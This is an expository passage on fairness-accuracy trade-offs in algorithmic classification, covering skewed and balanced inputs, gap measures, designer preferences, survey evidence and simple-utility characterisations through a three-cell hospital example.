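The proof for skew towards Red compares the Blue-best and smallest-gap points. Blue's error is at its minimum at the Blue-best point, so it cannot be lower at the smallest-gap point. The gap is strictly narrower there, so Red's error must have risen, and by more than Blue's. Under balance, the frontier is the Pareto frontier, so by definition no pair on it Pareto-dominates another.

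In the original example, cells 2 and 3 predict need less well for Blue than for Red. We can balance the inputs with a small change, setting Blue's positive rates in those cells to 0.9 and 0.1 so that the cells predict need equally well for both groups.

| | Original example | Balanced variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue's positive rates in cells 2 and 3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Red-best point | (0.13, 0.48) | (0.13, 0.36) |
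| Blue-best point | (0.23, 0.28) | (0.23, 0.16) |
| Smallest-gap point | (0.31, 0.31) | (0.207, 0.207) |
| Is the smallest-gap point on the Pareto frontier? | No | Yes |

Each group now has a lower error than the other at its own best point. The line of equal errors crosses the Pareto frontier where both errors are about 0.207. The hospital reaches this point by enrolling everyone in cell 2, nobody in cell 3 and about 23% of cell 1. Compared with the Blue-best point, this lowers Red's error and raises Blue's, so the hospital can equalize the errors without making both groups worse off.

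Suppose the hospital in this variant uses the Blue-best rule, and someone proposes a rule with errors of (0.25, 0.25) because it closes the gap between the groups, though it raises both errors. The current rule has a gap of 0.07, so it does not fairness-accuracy-dominate the proposal, and comparing only these two rules does not settle which is better. But (0.207, 0.207) also has zero gap, with lower errors for both groups. No weight on fairness can justify the proposal while that alternative is available. To apply the corollary, a regulator therefore has to know which other error pairs the inputs allow, as well as how the two rules perform.

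Skew justifies only some increases in both groups' errors. In the original example, it lets a designer defend the pairs between (0.23, 0.28) and (0.31, 0.31). Equal errors of (0.40, 0.40) remain indefensible because the hospital could have equal errors of 0.31. Liang and colleagues write in the published abstract that lowering accuracy for both groups is "justified" if and only if inputs are skewed. They mean that a designer with some preference consistent with fairness-accuracy dominance would choose to do so. Whether a hospital should ever make both groups worse off to close the gap between their errors is a separate moral question.

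Balance does not show that a classifier is good either. Suppose again that the hospital must enrol cell 1 whenever it enrols cell 2. In the original example, this restriction moves the Blue-best point to (0.55, 0.40), where Red has the higher error, so the problem becomes balanced. The conflict between fairness and accuracy for both groups disappears only because the restriction removes the better options. Equalizing the errors now gives each group an error of 0.424 instead of 0.31.

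More information can have the opposite effect. If the hospital in the balanced variant is allowed to use group identity, the best point for both groups is (0.13, 0.16), which is skewed towards Red. A designer who insists on equality would then raise Red's error to 0.16 without helping Blue, though both groups would still be better off than with an error of 0.207.

### Where balance and skew come from

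Liang and colleagues give two statistical examples. Both use squared loss and are easiest to follow when the algorithm predicts a number, such as next year's count of illnesses.

In the first, **the groups have unequal means**. Each group's outcome is its own function of the inputs plus random noise with the same variance in both groups. Each group's best rule predicts that group's mean, so its error is just the noise variance. Under the same rule, the other group's error is the noise variance plus the squared difference between the means. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the means always differ by 2. The best points are then (1, 5) and (5, 1), so the inputs are balanced, and predicting halfway between the means gives (2, 2). *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* likewise mentions equal noise variance as a case in which fairness may require trading one group's accuracy against the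 other's.

In the second case, **the groups have unequal noise**. The same function predicts both groups' outcomes, but Blue's are noisier, perhaps because clinics record Blue patients' histories less carefully. One rule is best for both groups, but it gives Blue the higher error. If the noise variance is 1 for Red and 3 for Blue, the shared best point is (1, 3), and the inputs are skewed towards Red.

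This second example also shows why Corollary 1 needs its proviso. A rule that departs from the best prediction increases each group's error by the average squared departure within that group. If the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, these increases are equal, so every rule leaves the gap at 2. The smallest-gap point is then also (1, 3), and the frontier is a single point despite the skew. To narrow the gap, a designer would need inputs that are more common in Red and would have to predict badly for people with those inputs.

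This exception rarely arises with misclassification loss and no limits on the rules. Tossing a fair coin for everyone gives errors of (0.5, 0.5), so a zero gap is always achievable. The smallest-gap point can therefore coincide with a best point only if that best point has equal errors.

### Other measures of the gap

Measuring unfairness by the square of the gap, or by any other increasing function of it, leaves the order unchanged, because the order depends only on which of two gaps is wider. Transforming the errors before comparing them can change the order. Liang and colleagues consider gaps of the form |φ(e_r) − φ(e_b)| for an increasing function φ. If φ is the logarithm, the gap depends on the ratio of the errors.

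Theorem 1 still holds, with the smallest-gap point redefined. Proposition O.2 in the online appendix compares the resulting frontiers. All such measures give the same frontier under balance. Under skew, a concave φ, such as the logarithm, gives a frontier at least as large as the ordinary one, and a convex φ gives one at most as large.

The choice of gap measure affects the frontier only if no feasible pair of group errors is equal. If an equal pair is feasible, every measure gives a gap of zero at the same pairs, so the smallest-gap point is the same under all of them. The three-cell example has such a pair, so its frontier is the same under ratios as under differences.

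Where equal errors are out of reach, the choice between measuring unfairness by differences or by ratios can greatly change the frontier. For example, if both groups have the same distribution of inputs but unequal noise, worse predictions might move the errors from (1, 3) to (2, 4). The difference stays at 2, but the ratio falls from 3 to 2. A designer who uses differences has one undominated option. For a designer who uses ratios, every step towards worse predictions counts as fairer, so the frontier extends to the worst predictions the system allows. Audits often report ratios, which calls for caution because a falling ratio may reflect only that the classifier has become worse for everyone.

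### Separate losses for accuracy and fairness

Measuring fairness by equal selection rates requires a different loss from the one used for accuracy. When the two losses differ, the pair of group errors no longer determines how fair a classifier is. In the three-cell hospital example, the two policies with errors of (0.31, 0.31) have different selection rates. Enrolling all of cell 2 and a quarter of cell 3 selects 50% of Red and 37.5% of Blue, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Enrolling three-quarters of cell 2 selects 30% of Red and 22.5% of Blue, a gap of 7.5 points.

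Liang and colleagues assign each error pair the smallest unfairness that any classifier with those errors can achieve. One pair dominates another if its errors are lower and its smallest unfairness is no greater. To find the fairness-accuracy frontier, the designer finds the Pareto frontier among the pairs within a given limit on unfairness, repeats this for every possible limit, and takes the union of these Pareto frontiers.

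By Theorem O.1, the result is a region with four edges: the ordinary Pareto frontier, the Pareto frontier among the fairest pairs, and the two paths that the Red-best and Blue-best points follow as the limit loosens. The frontier can therefore have area, whereas with a single loss it is always a curve.

Balance also needs a new definition, which requires the Pareto frontier among the fairest pairs to lie within the ordinary one. Proposition O.1 states that the two frontiers then coincide. The three-cell example is skewed when fairness means equal error rates but balanced when it means equal selection rates. The Red-best rule enrols 60% of Red and 70% of Blue, and the Blue-best rule enrols 40% and 30%. Halfway between them, at (0.18, 0.38), which is on the Pareto frontier, the hospital enrols half of each group. No designer with this view of fairness would choose (0.31, 0.31), although it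 gives the groups equal errors.

Suppose the only input is a yes-or-no test, and the groups test positive at different rates. The hospital can then equalize selection rates only by ignoring the test. If the best rule for both groups is to act on the result in the same way, equalizing selection rates reduces accuracy for both. Liang and colleagues prove that balance fails for such a test only in this situation.

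Liu and colleagues find that the two frontiers agree much less often than these small examples suggest. Proposition O.1 gives only a sufficient condition for agreement. Working in three dimensions, they show that the frontiers agree if and only if every pair on the fairness-accuracy frontier minimises some weighted average of the two accuracy errors, with no weight on fairness. If the feasible set has no kinks, this happens only when every point on the Pareto frontier is already perfectly fair.

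The reason is that a smooth surface is almost flat near its lowest point. If a Pareto-efficient classifier has some disparity, a slight adjustment can reduce the disparity noticeably while barely changing the weighted average of the errors. The adjusted classifier is no longer Pareto-efficient, but it is on the fairness-accuracy frontier. This doesn't happen in the three-cell example because the feasible set there has sharp edges, so even the smallest departure from the Pareto frontier measurably raises the weighted average. With rich inputs and separate losses, the conflict that Theorem 1 confines to skewed inputs is likely to be the normal case.

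### Three or more groups

For more than two groups, Liang and colleagues replace the gap with each group's distance from the average error. One list of errors dominates another if no group's error or distance is higher and at least one error or distance is lower. With two groups, each error lies half the gap from the average, so this definition reduces to the original order. They expect the broad outline of Theorem 1 to hold for more than two groups but do not prove it.

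The proposal is stricter than it looks. Suppose three groups have errors of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and a new classifier lowers the last to 0.27 without affecting the others. The worst-off group gains, no group loses, and the widest gap shrinks. But the new classifier does not dominate the old one, because the average falls from 0.20 to 0.19 and the middle group, which was at the average, is now 0.01 away from it. Each additional group adds another such condition, and with many groups the order may rank so few pairs of classifiers that the frontier excludes very few of them.

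## Linear, worst-group and absolute-difference preferences

Fairness-accuracy dominance rules out most feasible pairs but usually leaves a whole curve, and a designer needs a fuller ranking to choose one point on it. Liang and colleagues list several that economists and computer scientists have proposed:

- **Utilitarian:** minimise the average error in the whole population, p_r e_r + p_b e_b, where p_r and p_b are the groups' population shares.
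- **Freely weighted linear:** minimise γ_r e_r + γ_b e_b for any positive weights.
- **Worst-group**, or Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls: minimise the larger of the two errors.
- **Egalitarian:** minimise the gap, and use the average error only to break ties.
- **Capped:** minimise the average error among pairs whose gap is at most c. Pairs within the cap beat pairs outside it, and an egalitarian comparison ranks those outside.
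- **Accuracy first:** prefer the pair that Pareto-dominates the other. If neither does, prefer the smaller gap.

The table gives each designer's choice when the groups are equally large, the freely weighted designer counts Red's error three times as heavily as Blue's, and the cap is 0.02. In the balanced variant of the example, cells 2 and 3 predict need equally well for both groups.

| Designer | Three-cell example | Balanced variant | Three-cell example, group identity allowed |
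| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | (0.23, 0.28) | (0.23, 0.16) | (0.13, 0.28) |
| Linear, Red counts triple | (0.13, 0.48) | (0.13, 0.36) | (0.13, 0.28) |
| Worst-group | (0.23, 0.28) | (0.207, 0.207) | Any pair from (0.13, 0.28) to (0.28, 0.28) |
| Egalitarian | (0.31, 0.31) | (0.207, 0.207) | (0.28, 0.28) |
| Capped at 0.02 | (0.278, 0.298) | (0.213, 0.193) | (0.26, 0.28) |
| Accuracy first | (0.23, 0.28) | (0.207, 0.207) | (0.13, 0.28) |

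Three of the six designers choose the Blue-best point in the first column, so that choice alone does not distinguish them. In the balanced variant, the utilitarian chooses a different point from the other two. Those two choose different points from each other when group identity is available.

### Weighted averages

Ordinary training minimises the average error over the data, so a developer who ignores groups makes the utilitarian choice. In the three-cell example, moving from the Red-best to the Blue-best point raises Red's error by 0.10 and lowers Blue's by 0.20. A linear designer makes this move if γ_r is less than twice γ_b. A utilitarian's weights are population shares, so the hospital chooses the Blue-best point unless Red makes up more than two-thirds of its patients. As Liang and colleagues note, this rule automatically gives less weight to a minority's errors. A developer can undo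 this by counting each record from the smaller group several times in training.

If γ_r is exactly twice γ_b, linear designers are indifferent between all the pairs from the Red-best to the Blue-best point. At any other ratio they choose one of those two points, so no weights make a compromise such as (0.18, 0.38) the only best choice. No linear designer chooses a pair beyond the Blue-best point, because both errors rise there.

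### The worst-off group

*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) proposes the worst-group preference as a training objective, under the name in its title. Group distributionally robust optimisation, a technique for building models that hold up when the mix of groups changes, has the same objective. Both rest on the fact that the larger of two errors is the highest weighted average an opponent could produce by choosing the weights:

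max(e_r, e_b) = max over q in [0, 1] of q e_r + (1 − q) e_b.

Training can therefore alternate between shifting weight towards the group with the higher error and retraining the classifier on the new weighted average.

In the three-cell example, Blue has the higher error at both best points, so the weight keeps shifting to Blue and training ends at (0.23, 0.28). In the balanced variant, the weight on Red settles at two-thirds, where a linear designer is indifferent between the two best points. The solution, (0.207, 0.207), uses the Blue-best classifier with probability 77% and the Red-best classifier with probability 23%.

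*Minimax Group Fairness* compares this objective with the more familiar requirement of equal error rates. If a classifier gives both groups an error of g, the larger error under the worst-group solution is at most g, so neither group does worse.

The worst-group objective can leave ties, however. If the hospital may use group identity, Blue's error cannot fall below 0.28, and a worst-group designer does not care whether Red's is 0.13 or 0.28. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the largest error first, then the second largest, and so on. Here this selects (0.13, 0.28). The extra steps matter more with many groups, where minimising the largest error may barely constrain the others.

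A designer can also relax the worst-group objective to improve overall accuracy, and *Minimax Group Fairness* includes an algorithm for this trade-off. Suppose Red makes up 75% of patients. The utilitarian choice is then (0.13, 0.48), with an average error of 21.75%, and the worst-group choice is (0.23, 0.28), with an average of 24.25%. A designer who minimizes average error while keeping each group's error at or below 0.38 would choose (0.18, 0.38), with an average of 23%.

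The worst-group preference never mentions the gap, yet it is equivalent to a weight on it. For any two numbers,

max(a, b) = ½(a + b + |a − b|),

because if a is the larger, the right-hand side is ½(a + b + a − b) = a. Minimising the larger error therefore means maximising −½e_r − ½e_b − ½|e_r − e_b|. This is a simple utility with all three weights equal, and doubling it gives the weights of 1 that Liang and colleagues use.

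### Equality first or accuracy first

The egalitarian preference is the lexicographic preference described earlier, which no utility function represents, although it resembles the limit of a simple utility as the weight on the gap grows. A simple utility cannot represent it because a simple utility is continuous and the preference is not. For every ε > 0, the egalitarian prefers (0.90, 0.90) to (0.23, 0.23 + ε), because the first pair has no gap. At ε = 0 neither pair has a gap, and the tie-break selects (0.23, 0.23). A continuous utility that ranked (0.23, 0.23) strictly above (0.90, 0.90) would also rank (0.23, 0.23 + ε) above (0.90, 0.90) for small enough ε.

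For a given feasible set, a simple utility can still select the egalitarian pair. In the three-cell example, (0.31, 0.31) is the best pair if a designer puts a weight of ½ on each group's error and more than 1.1 on the gap between them. In general, the weight on the gap must exceed (1 + s)/(2(1 − s)), where s is the slope of the boundary just before the equal-error point. This threshold is 9.5 at a slope of 0.9 and grows without limit as the slope approaches 1, so no single weight works for every dataset.

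The accuracy-first ranking has a more basic problem. Liang and colleagues credit it to Viviano and Bradic (2023) and include it among preferences that they require to be total orders, but as they state it, it can run in a circle. Take three pairs:

- A = (0.23, 0.28), with a gap of 0.05
- B = (0.31, 0.31), with no gap
- C = (0.315, 0.275), with a gap of 0.04

A beats B because it has lower errors for both groups. B beats C because neither dominates the other and B has the smaller gap. C beats A for the same reason. The ranking is not transitive, so no utility function can represent it.

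A designer can avoid the circle by first finding the Pareto frontier and then choosing the point on it with the smallest gap. This procedure always gives an answer when the feasible set is closed, but the answer can depend on options it does not select. The procedure selects B from a list containing only B and C, but adding A eliminates B, and the procedure then selects C.

### A cap on the gap and a weight on it

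Many methods in fair machine learning train a classifier to be as accurate as possible subject to a cap on some disparity between groups. A cap of zero gives the egalitarian choice, provided that some classifier gives equal errors. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, show that this problem is a linear programme when an existing classifier's outputs are adjusted separately for each group. This is because the error and the group averages being compared are linear in the decision probabilities, and a cap on an absolute difference amounts to two linear inequalities. The cap can also apply to averages other than error rates. In their synthetic loan example, it applies to the average amount lent to each group, and closing that gap completely lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

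The hospital can set up its own problem in the same way. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities of enrolling a patient in each of the three cells. Red's error minus Blue's is then

0.15 − 0.30a₁ − 0.20a₂ + 0.20a₃,

which must lie between −c and c. With a cap of 0.02 and equally large groups, one solution is to enrol everyone in cell 2, nobody in cell 1 and 15% of cell 3. The errors are then (0.278, 0.298).

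Instead of a cap, a designer could use a penalty, minimising the average error plus λ times the gap. The two approaches are closely related. Let V(c) be the lowest average error achievable under cap c. Because the feasible set is convex, so is V, and its graph falls or stays level as the cap loosens. Draw a straight line that touches the graph at the chosen cap and lies nowhere above it, and let −λ be the slope of the line. For any other gap g,

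V(g) + λg ≥ V(c) + λc.

The capped choice therefore also minimises the penalised error. This λ is the cap's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which average error rises at the capped choice as the cap tightens toward equality.

In the three-cell example with equally large groups, V(c) is 0.255 for caps of 0.05 or more, because the utilitarian choice already satisfies them. For tighter caps, V(c) = 0.31 − 1.1c, so the multiplier is 1.1. If Red makes up 75% of patients, the utilitarian choice has a gap of 0.35. As the cap tightens from 0.35 to 0.05, the multiplier is only 0.083 points of average error per point of gap, because Blue's error falls while Red's rises. Below 0.05, both groups' errors rise and the multiplier jumps to 1.35.

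Every cap has a multiplier, but the multiplier alone may not determine the choice. With equally large groups, a designer with λ = 1 chooses the Blue-best point and one with λ = 1.2 chooses (0.31, 0.31). At λ = 1.1, every pair on the line between those points is equally good, so only the cap singles out (0.278, 0.298). The training method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* handles this by raising the multiplier while the gap exceeds the cap, lowering it otherwise, and randomising among the classifiers it finds. If the frontier curves smoothly, without straight stretches, the multiplier alone identifies the point.

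Caps and penalties also respond differently to new data. In the balanced variant, the same cap of 0.02 has a multiplier of 0.167, because equalising errors there helps Red. A fixed penalty of λ = 0.5 would close the gap completely in the variant and leave it unchanged in the original example. A fixed cap would produce a gap of 0.02 in both, but the multipliers would differ by a factor of more than six. A regulator who writes a cap into law therefore commits to a level of equality before knowing how much overall error it will add.

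### When a weight on the gap conflicts with Pareto dominance

A large enough weight on the gap makes a designer favour raising one group's error even if the other group gains nothing. To find the threshold, suppose Blue has the higher error. The gap is then e_b − e_r, and the simple utility becomes

−(γ_r − γ_f) e_r − (γ_b + γ_f) e_b.

If γ_f exceeds γ_r, the coefficient on Red's error is positive, so utility rises when Red's error rises. On the other side of the diagonal, where Red has the higher error, the same happens to Blue if γ_f exceeds γ_b. A simple utility therefore never ranks a pair above one that Pareto-dominates it only if

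γ_f ≤ min(γ_r, γ_b).

The condition is also sufficient. Neither error rises along the straight line from a pair of errors to a Pareto improvement. When the condition holds, utility never falls along the part of this line on either side of the diagonal, so it does not fall overall.

The worst-group preference is exactly at this limit because its three weights are equal, which is why the designer is indifferent when group identity is available. While Blue has the higher error, the coefficient on Red's error is zero, so reducing Red's error from 0.28 to 0.13 has no value. The designer would choose (0.13, 0.28) if γ_f were slightly smaller and (0.28, 0.28) if it were slightly larger.

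Exceeding the limit does not always change the choice. With γ_r = γ_b = 1 and γ_f = 1.5, a designer would raise Red's error alone to narrow the gap. But in the three-cell example without group identity, narrowing the gap by one percentage point raises Red's error by 1.6 points and Blue's by 0.6, so the designer still chooses the Blue-best point. The designer chooses (0.31, 0.31) only if γ_f is above 2.2.

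A cap can commit a regulator to such weights without anyone noticing. When the groups are equally large and each error has a weight of ½, the limit on γ_f is also ½. In the three-cell example, any cap below 0.05 has a multiplier of at least 1.1, more than twice the limit. In the balanced variant, the multiplier is 0.167, well below the limit. The same legal rule is therefore compatible with respecting Pareto dominance in the balanced variant but not in the three-cell example.

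### What people choose

Economists have studied these preferences mainly by asking people to divide money. Liang and colleagues say that 31% of subjects chose dominated but more equal allocations, citing *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007). *Pareto Damaging Behaviors* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005), a working paper, reports an experiment on exactly this kind of choice, and its counts suggest a lower share.

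In that experiment, 58 people at the University of California, Berkeley, each made 50 decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. The options formed a step-shaped set with only two efficient allocations, one best for the chooser and one best for the partner. To make the payoffs more equal, the chooser usually had to give up tokens that nobody then received. Fisman and colleagues analysed 2,636 decisions after excluding five subjects who often chose options worse for both people, and a few similar choices by others.

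Of these decisions, 762 (28.9%) were dominated. This is close to 31%, but it is a share of decisions, not subjects, and more than half of the dominated decisions made the payoffs less equal. Choosers gave up their own money in 213 decisions, always to reduce inequality. When they destroyed the partner's money, they increased inequality in 424 of 513 cases. Only 10 of the 53 remaining subjects (19%) showed a pattern of giving up their own payoff for equality. Hardly any of the dominated choices hurt both people, so these choices resemble raising Red's error alone more than moving from (0.23, 0.28) to (0.31, 0.31).

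Fisman and colleagues classify subjects with a formula from the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. The formula gives the partner's payoff weight ρ when the chooser is ahead and σ when the chooser is behind, and gives the chooser's own payoff the remaining weight. This is the simple utility in different notation, with payoffs in place of errors. If the chooser is Red and γ_r + γ_b = 1, then ρ = γ_b + γ_f and σ = γ_b − γ_f. Their "difference aversion" pattern requires σ to be negative, so γ_f exceeds γ_b, which violates the Pareto condition. Seven subjects fitted the "social welfare" pattern, which satisfies the condition.

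The largest category, with 26 subjects, fitted neither pattern. These subjects always or nearly always took the most they could for themselves and, among the options that allowed this, chose the one that gave their partner the most. Their preference, like the egalitarian one, is a lexicographic ranking that no simple utility can represent.

Experiments with money are an imperfect guide to algorithm design because the chooser is one of the two parties. In the best-known model of inequality aversion, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, the chooser places no value on the partner's payoff itself, so γ_b is zero and any concern about the gap breaks the Pareto condition. *Direct Tests*, an analysis of such experiments, shows that a chooser who is behind therefore needs extra money to accept a further gain for the partner. A regulator who belongs to neither group has less reason to ignore one side's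 interests.

Researchers have recently surveyed people about algorithms directly. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, recruited 777 people in the United States and assigned each to one scenario: health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. In the question about fairness versus accuracy, the options ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to a system that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect. Depending on the scenario, between 68% (hiring) and 80% (prison) chose one of the two more accurate options, and between 37% and 45% accepted strong bias.

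This suggests that most people would not accept large losses of accuracy for equality, but we cannot tell how much they would accept or calculate a weight, because the options used words such as "slightly" and "highly" rather than numbers. Favouring brunettes is also a mild stand-in for racial or economic disadvantage, and some participants said that favouring one group seemed better than marginalising one. Others called inaccurate results unfair in themselves, so they did not separate accuracy from fairness as a simple utility does.

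By contrast, *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* found broad support for putting equity first in a national survey. It concerns online advertising for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, where reaching more Spanish speakers means enrolling fewer people in total. The two results are compatible, because Bosri and colleagues' participants had to accept less accurate results in general, with no stated benefit to anyone, while in the SNAP case a disadvantaged group gains from the sacrifice. The SNAP choice resembles moving along the Pareto frontier towards the worse-off group, which a worst-group designer would also support.

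A third study, *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), challenges the model itself. Its 85 participants, most of whom had some technical training, rated the fairness of cancer-detection systems for two racial groups. In one example, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three joint systems, with accuracies of 88% for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% and 78%.

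When the separate models differed like this, participants on average rated the unequal system fairest. They rated it significantly above the equal compromise and generally above the system that was 88% accurate for both races, though the evidence for the second comparison was weaker. The unequal system has errors (0.12, 0.22), and the 88% system has errors (0.12, 0.12). The second pair has a lower error for Race B, the same error for Race A and no gap, so it fairness-accuracy-dominates the first, and no simple utility can rank the first pair higher.

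Participants rated fairness, and they might still have chosen the better system for a hospital. But the result suggests that people judge a gap partly by its source. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated equal systems higher. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point, which a utility defined only on the final errors cannot include.

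### Eliciting the weights

If a designer has a simple utility, a few comparisons can reveal its weights. Suppose that when Blue has the higher error, the designer would accept at most 3 extra points of error for Red to lower Blue's by 1. The ratio of the coefficients, (γ_r − γ_f)/(γ_b + γ_f), is then 1/3. Suppose also that when Red has the higher error, the designer would accept at most 3 extra points for Blue to lower Red's by 1. Then (γ_r + γ_f)/(γ_b − γ_f) = 3. Solving the two equations gives γ_r = γ_b = 2γ_f. Comparisons on only one side of the diagonal would not be enough, because there a concern about the gap can't be distinguished from a greater concern for the worse-off group.

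Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, developed a general version of this method. Their metric is a cost made up of two parts. One is a weighted sum of the whole population's error rates, with separate weights for different kinds of mistake. The other is a weighted sum of the absolute differences between groups in each rate, and a number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two. The algorithm asks only which of two classifiers is better, and proceeds in three steps:

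1. It compares classifiers whose error rates are the same for every group. The differences are zero, so the answers reveal the weights on the different kinds of mistake.
2. It holds some groups at the rates of a trivial classifier, such as one that gives everyone the same decision, and varies the others. The sign of every difference is then known, the absolute values turn into ordinary linear terms, and the answers reveal the weights on the differences.
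3. It finds λ by a binary search, narrowing the range with each comparison.

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, and the method tolerates wrong answers when two classifiers are almost equally good. Hiranandani and colleagues tested it on 100 randomly generated metrics for each combination of two to five classes and two to five groups, and recovered weights close to the true ones. They also used the recovered metrics to rank 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. These rankings almost exactly matched those of the true metrics and were better than rankings based on common default choices.

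A computer answered all the questions in these tests, so they show that the method works if the answers come from a metric of the assumed form. People may be less consistent, and the participants in Tong and colleagues' study gave ratings that no such metric could produce. Pairwise questions are at least practical on a large scale. Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)*, had 9,000 respondents choose between pairs of decision-makers for bail and bank loans, with profiles that varied on three performance measures. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) instead asked 75 participants to rate the fairness of a tool for matching organ donors with recipients on a seven-point scale, and estimated the weight that the group as a whole gave to each of three fairness criteria. Those weights compare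 fairness criteria with one another and do not measure how much accuracy people would give up for any of them.

Further questions can test whether the assumed form of the designer's utility is right. Under a simple utility, the acceptable trade between Red's and Blue's errors is the same whether the gap is 2 points or 20, as long as the same group is worse off. A designer who tolerates small gaps but objects strongly to large ones would give different answers at the two gaps. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the method to such designers by allowing a penalty that depends on the squared differences.

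## When a rule on the frontier maximises a simple utility

Recovering a designer's weights takes many comparisons, but an outside observer often sees only one choice, the classifier that a hospital or bank actually uses. In Proposition 1 of their working paper, Liang and colleagues prove that some simple utility makes this classifier the best one available exactly when its error pair lies on the fairness-accuracy frontier. The proposition applies to each choice separately and does not imply that the designer actually has a simple utility.

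### Four equivalent conditions

A fairness-accuracy preference is one that ranks a pair strictly above every pair it fairness-accuracy-dominates. Proposition 1 is part of a stronger result, Proposition A.1, by which the following are equivalent for a feasible pair e*:

1. e* is on the fairness-accuracy frontier.
2. e* is a best feasible pair for some fairness-accuracy preference.
3. e* is the only best feasible pair for some fairness-accuracy preference.
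4. e* is a best feasible pair for some simple utility.

If a feasible pair e* maximises a simple utility, it is on the frontier. If another feasible pair dominated e*, it would have a lower error for at least one group, no higher error for the other and no wider gap. Since γ_r and γ_b are positive and γ_f is not negative, that pair would have a higher utility, so e* would not maximise the utility.

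This step fails if the weight on either group's error is zero. Suppose the hospital in the three-cell example is allowed to use group identity and cares only about Red's error. It is then indifferent between all pairs in which Red's error is 0.13, including (0.13, 0.28) and (0.13, 0.72), even though the first dominates the second.

The harder direction is finding positive weights for each point on the frontier. The method depends on whether the boundary falls or rises at that point.

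### Supporting lines on the Pareto frontier

A supporting line touches a convex set and has the whole set on one side. Every boundary point of a convex set has at least one such line. If the line slopes downwards and the set lies above it, its slope gives the weights of a linear utility whose highest value in the set is where the line touches.

In the three-cell example, the edge from the Red-best point to the Blue-best point lies on the line 2e_r + e_b = 0.74. At the other two corners of the feasible set, 2e_r + e_b is 2.26, so no feasible pair has a value below 0.74. Every point on the edge is therefore optimal for linear designers who weight Red's error exactly twice as heavily as Blue's.

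The same works for any edge of the Pareto frontier. If Blue's error falls by k for each unit that Red's rises, the weights are k on Red's error and 1 on Blue's, both positive. If a single pair minimises both groups' errors, the Pareto frontier has no edges, but any positive weights select that pair.

### Splitting the slope of a rising edge

When the inputs are skewed towards Red, the frontier continues past the Blue-best point along edges that slope upwards. A supporting line there is e_b − m e_r = constant, with slope 0 ≤ m < 1. A linear utility that is highest on this line has a weight of −m on Red's error, so unless m is 0, the utility rises as Red becomes worse off.

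The proof reinterprets the negative weight as the combined effect of two concerns. The designer wants Red's error to be low but also wants the gap to be small, and raising Red's error narrows the gap. The argument for a pair e* on such an edge has three steps and uses costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

1. The whole feasible set lies on or above the line through the edge. No feasible pair therefore has a lower value of e_b − m e_r than e* does.
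2. Choose any γ_f strictly between m and 1, and set γ_r = γ_f − m and γ_b = 1 − γ_f. Both are positive, and

   γ_r e_r + γ_b e_b + γ_f (e_b − e_r) = e_b − m e_r.

By step 1, e* minimises the left-hand side.
3. Replacing the signed gap e_b − e_r with the absolute gap |e_r − e_b| leaves the cost of e* unchanged, because Blue's error there is at least as high as Red's. No other pair's cost falls, so e* still has the lowest cost, and the new cost is that of a simple utility.

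Step 2 works because rising edges of the frontier always have slopes below 1.

In the three-cell example, m is 0.375. Setting γ_f halfway between 0.375 and 1 makes it 0.6875 and leaves a weight of 0.3125 for each group's error. Dividing all three weights by 0.3125 gives 1 for each group's error and 2.2 for γ_f. At these weights, (0.23, 0.28) and (0.31, 0.31) both have a cost of 0.62, as does every pair between them.

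Step 3 rules out unwanted ties further along the edge. With the signed gap, (0.55, 0.40) would also have a loss of 0.62, because the hospital could reduce its loss by making Red worse off than Blue. With the absolute gap, the loss at that point is 1.28.

### Being the only best choice

The third condition in Proposition A.1 requires e* to have no ties. For any point e* on the frontier, Liang and colleagues construct a preference that meets this condition. It scores each pair by a decreasing function of the sum of the two errors, with values between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the score of e* and of every pair that dominates e*. Since e* is on the frontier, no feasible pair dominates it, so e* is the only feasible pair that receives the extra 1.

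This preference is consistent with fairness-accuracy dominance, but it is hard to believe anyone holds it. If e* is (0.18, 0.38), a pair with the same Red error and a Blue error of 0.3801 gets none of the bonus. More ordinary preferences can also produce unique choices. A designer who minimises 4.22e_r² + e_b², and so cares more about each error as it grows, chooses a single pair extremely close to (0.18, 0.38).

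A simple utility can't do the same. When Blue has the higher error, the utility is linear in the two errors, so if a pair in the middle of an edge is optimal, the pairs on either side of it along that edge are too. The only exception is a pair with equal errors, where the formula for the gap changes. So every simple utility has a best pair either at a corner of the feasible set or at a point with equal errors.

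In the three-cell example, every designer with a simple utility has an optimal choice among three pairs: the Red-best, Blue-best and smallest-gap points. The rest of the frontier matters only to designers with other preferences, such as the one who caps the gap at 0.02. Every point on the frontier maximises some simple utility, but only if points that tie for the maximum are counted.

### The link to complete classes

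Liang and colleagues describe Proposition 1 as in the spirit of Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's complete class theorem. Their 1951 paper, *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, covers problems with finitely many distributions and decisions. The statistician does not know which distribution produced the data and compares decision rules by their expected loss under each one. Lecture notes by Hult define a class of rules as complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it has no higher expected loss under any distribution and a lower one under at least one.

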